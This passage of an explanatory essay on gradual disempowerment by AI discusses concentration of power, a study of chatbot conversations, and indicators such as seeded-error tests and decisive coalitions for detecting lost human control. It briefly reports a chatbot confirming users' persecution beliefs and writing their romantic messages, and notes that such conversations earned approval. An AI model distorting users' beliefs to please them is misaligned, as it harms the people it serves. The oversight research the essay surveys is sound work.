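Commenters on Greenblatt's post were doubtful. One asked why the result would favor citizens if each had a weak model and the government ran tens of thousands of stronger ones. Another asked what a representative could do for a worker with nothing left to bargain with.

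In the insurance cases, few patients appealed refusals, so such a representative would make careless refusals far more expensive for insurers if it filed a good appeal for every patient. But it could do little more for a customer of the German bank than suggest another bank, because the consultant had no power to change a refusal. People would tend to check a good representative less and less, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, so the proposal depends on the AI remaining loyal when nobody is checking.

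### Power for a few people, or for none

Greenblatt doubts that the declining value of human labor would disempower all humans, but finds it quite plausible that power would become concentrated in a smaller group. He thinks AI systems whose goals conflict with people's are a more likely threat to humanity as a whole.

*The Intelligence Curse* makes the related argument that once capital and control over AI matter much more than workers, powerful people and institutions have less reason to keep up their side of the social contract. It rejects the view that this is inevitable.

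The workplace cases fit a transfer of power between people better than a loss of power by everyone. Power did not always move to the top in these cases, though. Cigna's managers and the German bank's software supplier gained authority, but so did hospital technologists and back-office police staff.

The concept remains vague, which makes it hard to judge how much the disagreement matters. One commenter on Douglas's post could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the original article's claims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. The six steps do not specify how much influence people would have to lose, or over what, to count as disempowered.

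### When people defer to a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a more precise definition, but it applies to individuals. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions go against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

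The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. The researchers separately looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

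| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development. In the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or wrote complete romantic messages for them.

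Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, including within the riskiest topics. The researchers could not determine why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

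The figures are rough. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, but the scale had only four levels, so this allows a good deal of error. The researchers saw each conversation separately and could not follow what people did afterward, so most of the evidence concerns what could happen to users of one company's chatbot. Anthropic researchers led the study of their employer's chatbot, and two of the four authors, Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

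Authority can shift inside an organization without disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it. A hiring manager can understand every application on her shortlist and choose according to her own values, yet have no say over the applications that the software removed. Software development can have a low rate of disempowerment by their definition even if a coding agent makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, because the programmer may understand and welcome the arrangement.

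A chatbot user who regrets sending an AI-written message usually bears much of the harm, and can stop using the chatbot. An employee may have to keep using her employer's software, and its mistakes often harm an applicant or a patient. The two studies of influence also treat lost skills differently. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering for someone who has GPS. An organization has more reason to care about such a loss, because it needs people with the skill if it ever wants to stop using the tool.

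Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the AI has distorted the values the teams express in their work. Economically important work would then drift away from what people want. The study did not test this because it did not follow anyone's work after the conversation ended.

### From one organization to a whole society

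Losses in separate organizations do not necessarily add up. If one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply to another. Suppose she applies to ten employers whose screening tools each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the tools differ and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 30 percent.

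The argument for worrying about gradual disempowerment would be stronger with evidence that many organizations rely on one model and that it makes the same mistakes for all of them. Many lenders already use SCHUFA's credit scores, and several insurers hired naviHealth to manage care after hospital stays. But a shared supplier can also make errors easier to correct, because one court ruling or software update can affect all its customers.

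Another link would be the loss of human skills that no competitor can afford to rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, even before it does. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar "capacity cascade" in future governments. Experts leave institutions that keep diverting them to the latest crisis, and once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have ways to contest automated decisions. A simulation can show that such a collapse is possible under its assumptions, but not whether or when real institutions will reach that point.

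The high cost of reversing a loss would not by itself make the loss permanent. Suppose a hospital had to spend 4 percent of its budget to restore its staff's skills, while it and its competitors had profit margins of 2 percent. It could not afford to act alone, but a law could require every hospital to restore those skills and allow them all to raise their prices. For the loss to last, lawmakers would also have to be unwilling or unable to act. Evidence that companies had used their savings from automation to block such a law would connect a loss inside organizations to one in politics. In the eight cases, courts and regulators more often pushed against such losses.

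The most direct evidence of gradual disempowerment would be organizations trying to take decisions back and failing. Poland and the Dutch police gave up their systems while they still employed people who could do the work without them. The German bank would find this harder if it ended its software contract after its last consultant with experience judging loans had retired.

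## Early warning indicators and how to test them

To learn in time that it is losing the ability to judge loans, the German bank would have to take measurements before its experienced consultants leave. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the American research organization RAND, policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Overrides are the easiest of these to count, but the count alone means little.

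### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 5 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers override 1 percent. If all 100 overrides correct an error, the reviewers catch 100 of 500 errors, or 20 percent. If only 20 do, the catch rate is 4 percent, and the other 80 overrides replace a good recommendation with a bad one, which raises the total number of errors from 500 to 560.

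If the vendor improves the system until only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, reviewers who still override 1 percent could be catching every error.

| System's error rate | Override rate | Overrides that correct an error | Catch rate | Wrong outcomes after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 100 of 100 | 20% | 400 |
| 5% | 1% | 20 of 100 | 4% | 560 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0 |

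The override rate is more useful when compared with the error rate, because dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override only 1 percent, they miss at least four in five errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for supervising AI that writes and tests software, recommends this comparison. Reviewers who never override a system that sometimes errs are not reviewing its recommendations in practice, even if the official procedure requires them to.

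The comparison can expose poor review, but a matching rate doesn't confirm that review is good. Reviewers who override 5 percent of recommendations at random would match the system's error rate but catch only about 25 of the 500 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends looking at reviewers' reasons, the time they spend and some individual cases as well.

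An organization also has to measure the system's error rate, for example by having experts redo a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. This takes many cases when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, uses the standard statistical rule that if n independent checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a system errs less than 1 percent of the time would therefore take about 300 checks with no errors.

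### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The organization puts known wrong recommendations into the workflow, under safe conditions, and counts how many the reviewers correct. If they catch 30 of 200, the catch rate is 15 percent. The standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 20 percent. The real uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers of differing skill each handled many of the planted errors.

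A test of this size can distinguish good review from bad, but it could easily miss a gradual decline. If reviewers caught 20 of 200 a year later, the drop from 15 to 10 percent could be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, the organization would need nearly 700 planted errors in each test. It would also need to mix in correct recommendations and count how many of those the reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

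*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, starts from an independently verified answer and introduces one known error. It then compares the AI's responses to a neutral request and to an explicit instruction to look for errors. The same comparison would be informative for human reviewers. If they catch 15 percent of errors in ordinary work but 80 percent when told to look for them, they have the skill but need more time or a stronger reason to check, so retraining them would achieve little.

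### Thirty years of practice is not needed: what airports measured in four

An organization that wants to plant errors can learn from airports, which have long done so with baggage X-rays. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags and records whether the security officer notices them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes four years of results from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 officers.

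They first asked how many planted images it takes to tell good officers from poor ones. About 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that roughly 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 20 images, k is 0.2 and the reliability falls to about 0.32. A hospital that planted 20 errors a year for each doctor could therefore learn something about the department, but it should not use the scores to rank or discipline individual doctors.

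The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted images therefore helped predict how officers did with real items, but they overstated it. Officers found 79 percent of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted images, some of which looked artificial. Scores on planted images also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had improved or had come to recognize the images.

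Planting errors can make reviewers better at catching them, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. The airport added threats to about 3 percent of bags, far more than officers would otherwise see. A test that raises an office's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30 may also make reviewers more alert than usual.

Errors of omission need a different test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in legal work, where a lawyer can look up a citation that an AI invented, but nothing in the draft points to a ruling the AI left out. A test that plants only visible mistakes would therefore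 overstate how well people check AI summaries.

### The limits of a planted error

An error planted in live work can hurt someone if the reviewer misses it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of an approval step becomes an incident if the bad result takes effect. The organization needs a second barrier that stops every planted error before it reaches a patient, an applicant or a live computer system. If it cannot guarantee that, it can plant errors in closed cases instead, although reviewers may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake. Allegheny County's display fault was a rare unplanned test on live cases.

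Staff also deserve fair treatment. The airport's officers knew the software monitored them, and it notified them immediately when they found a planted image. An employer can similarly tell staff that it plants errors without revealing which cases contain them. If it punishes people for low scores, they may start rejecting anything that looks like a test or warning one another.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends such tests, but a commenter on the post objected that they ignore institutional incentives. People may recognize an error and do nothing because they fear liability, and an organization may respond slowly even when someone reports an error correctly.

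Suppose reviewers notice 60 of 200 planted errors but report only 30, because each report delays a case and hurts their performance rating. The test shows a 15 percent reporting rate, the same as for inattentive reviewers who notice 30 and report them all. If managers then act on only 10 of the 30 reports, 5 percent of the errors lead to a correction. An organization can partly address this problem by running the test under the usual targets, asking reviewers afterward what they noticed, and tracking whether anyone acts on each report. Liability is harder to reproduce, since nobody can sue over a planted error that never takes effect.

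### Counting who can decide

A catch rate describes how people review single recommendations. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study groups that decide together in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

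The three proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to those. Suppose, for example, that three managers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, decide by majority vote. Any two of them can settle the matter, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, each made up of two humans.

Now the company gives two AI systems a vote each. A majority of five is three, which makes ten minimal coalitions:

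| Members of the minimal coalition | Number of coalitions |
| --- | --- |
| Three managers | 1 |
| Two managers and one AI system | 6 |
| One manager and two AI systems | 3 |

The three managers still hold 60 percent of the votes, but only one of the ten possible three-vote majorities is all human, so they can now win without an AI system's support only if all three agree. If the two AI systems always vote alike, as they might if they run on the same model, any single manager who sides with them wins.

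Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, one of three pathways by which AI can reduce human control in the model. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If Ben and Cleo left the committee of five and nobody replaced them, the AI systems would have two of the three remaining votes and could outvote Ana. The third pathway is agenda control.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A company whose founder decides everything also meets this condition, so a monitor would have to check who is in the coalition to tell whether people have lost control to AI. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend tracking the human composition of decisive coalitions over time and considering minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure.

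The count works best where people and AI systems have recognizable votes, and in most of the eight cases they did not. It also measures formal authority, which may differ from real authority. If Ana always copies an AI system's vote, she still counts as a human member of every coalition she joins. A company could exploit this by appointing people who reliably vote as the software suggests.

### Options that never reach the vote

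Agenda control leaves the voting count unchanged because, in Boudreaux's words, "the AI doesn't cast a vote itself". Suppose software selects five of 300 applicants, and the original three managers choose a new employee from those five. Any two managers can still settle the choice, and all three minimal coalitions still consist only of humans. But no coalition of managers can hire any of the other 295.

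The company would have to measure this separately. It could pick 40 of the 295 rejected applicants at random, mix their files with those of the five selected applicants, and ask the managers to judge them all without seeing the scores. If the managers would have interviewed four of the 40, the software probably excluded about 30 applicants they would have wanted to meet. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 70.

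A high number could be a false alarm, since managers may like applicants who would turn out to be poor employees. The number measures only how far the software's choices differ from the managers'. A company could also game it by loosening the filter during the check. Some companies would have no human rejections to examine. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

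### Six other indicators

Other measurements can show why a catch rate is low, or warn of trouble where nobody can plant errors safely.

| Indicator | Data needed | Possible false alarm | How someone could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per decision | How long reviewers spend, which files they open, and how long a careful review takes | Simple cases or a clearer display make reviewers faster | Reviewers leave files open while doing something else |
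| Who sets thresholds and defaults | A dated record of each change, who proposed it and who could refuse it | A vendor fixes an obvious fault that the customer would have wanted fixed | A committee approves every vendor setting without discussing it |
| Reasons without the tool | Reviewers' judgments and reasons from before they see the recommendation | A good expert explains her judgment badly | Reviewers learn stock reasons or get them from another AI tool |
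| Performance with the tool off | Results on similar cases before adoption, with the tool, and without it | The cases have become harder | Managers assign the best staff or the easiest cases to the test |
| Cost of an override | Extra minutes and approvals, and effects on workload, pay and ratings | A required approval gives staff someone to share the responsibility with | Managers abolish the form but keep the target |
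| Time to restore human operation | How long staff take to reach normal volume and quality without the tool | Outdated passwords delay the first drill | Managers announce the drill early and bring in extra staff |

Time per decision is most informative when it is too short for a real review, as with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim. An organization can often estimate it without watching anyone, by dividing working hours by caseload. A reviewer with seven hours for 400 files has an average of 63 seconds for each. If a careful review takes four minutes, she can properly review only 105 of them.

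However, a faster review is not always a worse one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Confidence is therefore a poor indicator too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems.

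Published advice conflicts on what organizations should do when reviewers have too little time per case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favors letting AI take reversible actions within set limits and auditing a sample afterward. If 1,000 actions include 50 errors, reviewers who must approve every action and catch only 4 percent of errors will find two. Careful reviewers who check a random tenth of the actions and catch 80 percent of the errors in it will find four on average. But under new UK draft guidance, as summarized in *Automated decision making* by the law firm Burges Salmon, human involvement is meaningful only if someone assesses every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. This makes sense for job applications, because auditing other people's files doesn't help an applicant the software wrongly rejected.

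The indicator for thresholds and defaults concerns who holds authority, which catch rates do not measure. The record of changes should include targets set outside the software, such as the margin that UnitedHealthcare's managers reportedly set around its forecasts.

Asking a reviewer for her reasons works best before she sees the tool's recommendation, because afterward she may simply defend it. Suppose she records her own judgment on 200 yes-or-no cases and disagrees with the tool on 40, and the tool later proves right on 20 of those. If she switches to the tool's answer in 36 of the 40, she abandons at least 16 correct judgments. In those cases she knew enough to overrule the tool but lacked the confidence or incentive to do it. Recording a judgment first takes time, and an employer that cares mainly about speed will be tempted to drop the step.

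Performance with the tool off shows whether people could do the work themselves, but only if someone also measured it before the tool arrived. A change in patients or workload can easily distort the comparison, as the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study shows. A single measurement may also mislead if people's behavior has not settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their old practice.

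Nobody has a reliable general figure for how fast capacity declines. Sahoo assumes in a simulation that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, citing a finding that people who rely on AI lose 10 to 15 percent of their skill a month. Even at 10 percent a month, people would keep only 28 percent of their skill after a year, while Sahoo's institutions would keep 92 percent of their capacity. An institution can lose capacity more slowly than its members do, but a gap this wide makes the 8 percent little more than a guess. A hospital would learn more by testing its own staff than by relying on that figure.

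How hard it is to override a system depends partly on what happens to the person afterward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that where employers measure how many cases people process, overriding should not hurt anyone's career, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. This indicator should not be read alone, because workers in Allegheny County often overruled their tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

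The time to restore human operation is the indicator that comes closest to measuring whether a loss of control would last. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week and has ten people who can each judge 40 a week without software. The bank could switch the software off in a minute, but its staff could then handle only 400 applications a week. If training the other 15 people it needs takes six months, the time to restore human operation is six months.

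### Checklists, complaints and dashboards

Regulators have begun asking organizations for some of this information. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, released a checklist for assessing human oversight of automated decisions. EDPS (2026) describes it as a self-assessment tool for reflection and finding gaps. According to DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, appeals, how the causes of failures are investigated, and operators' authority to override or suspend a system.

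A completed checklist can show that an organization has a procedure without showing that it works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. It recommends explicit tests of a person's power to review instead of claims that a person is involved. Examples include a seeded-error test and a drill in which an operator actually suspends the system.

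Complaints are an imperfect substitute because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out, people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. The paper suggests also measuring how long appeals take, how often they succeed, and whether a different person reexamines the case. Few Medicare Advantage patients appealed their denials, so a low number of complaints there would have been weak evidence that reviewers were doing well.

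Public dashboards mostly cover society as a whole. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, collects metrics and news on AI's influence across economic, cultural and social systems. Such a site can show where AI is taking over work people used to do, but greater use of AI does not necessarily mean people have less control.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics could show heavy AI use even if people had lost no control. For example, everyone might use AI to write all their code and still get exactly the programs they want. The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and checking whether people can predict what a system will do. It also considers formal measures of how much someone can bring about, but notes that a remote control for the universe would not empower a person who did not know what its buttons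 did.

The objection is convincing for adoption figures used alone. A programmer who understands the task she delegates may use the same product for the same number of hours as one who cannot follow the agent's work. Sharma and colleagues similarly state that deferring to an AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. Adoption figures can still help an organization decide where to test first, since an unused tool cannot weaken anyone's skills.

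### Why one number will not do

In a post on research projects, Douglas calls for a representative set of indicators, including some way to account for important things that are hard to measure. He warns that people could improve the indicators instead of the underlying problem, and that governments may have reasons to reduce human influence. An agency that wants to keep a tool should not be the only one to choose the tests.

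*AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index that illustrates what a portfolio of indicators might contain. The index is an attempt to measure how exposed countries are to AI-related threats to democracy, using 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 that are not. It is meant to detect small early triggers, because existing indices record only threats that have already materialized and the damage may be hard to reverse.

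Combining many indicators into one score can hide an early warning from one of them. Suppose a hospital averages ten indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and its catch rate falls from 80 to 20 while the rest stay the same. The overall score drops by only six points. Publishing the indicators separately would make the fall obvious, though managers could then draw attention to whichever indicators look better.

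Comparing the indicators can also help identify the problem. If the catch rate falls but performance with the tool off holds steady, this suggests that people still have the skill but have stopped checking. If both fall, people may be losing the skill. If both hold steady while more good options disappear before anyone sees them, the problem is agenda control, and better training for reviewers would not help.

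### Whether any indicator predicts a lasting loss

No indicator has yet been shown to predict a lasting loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux report that there are no widely accepted metrics even for tracking the decline in human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised as a task for future research. It suggests that long-term studies or methods like those used to forecast time series might eventually detect the decline early.

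A convincing test would record the indicators in many organizations and return years later to see which ones had tried to take decisions back and failed. Suppose 20 of 200 organizations failed, and a low catch rate had flagged 50, including 15 of those 20. The indicator would have flagged 75 percent of the failures, but 35 of its 50 alarms would have been false. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how organizations respond to an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if a hospital responds with an afternoon of practice without AI, but it could harm patients if the hospital abandons a useful tool.

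Such a study would take years, and organizations that failed to recover might be reluctant to say so. Software outages could test part of the question sooner. A hospital that had measured its staff's catch rate and unaided performance in the spring could check whether either figure predicted how well each department coped when the system went down in the fall.
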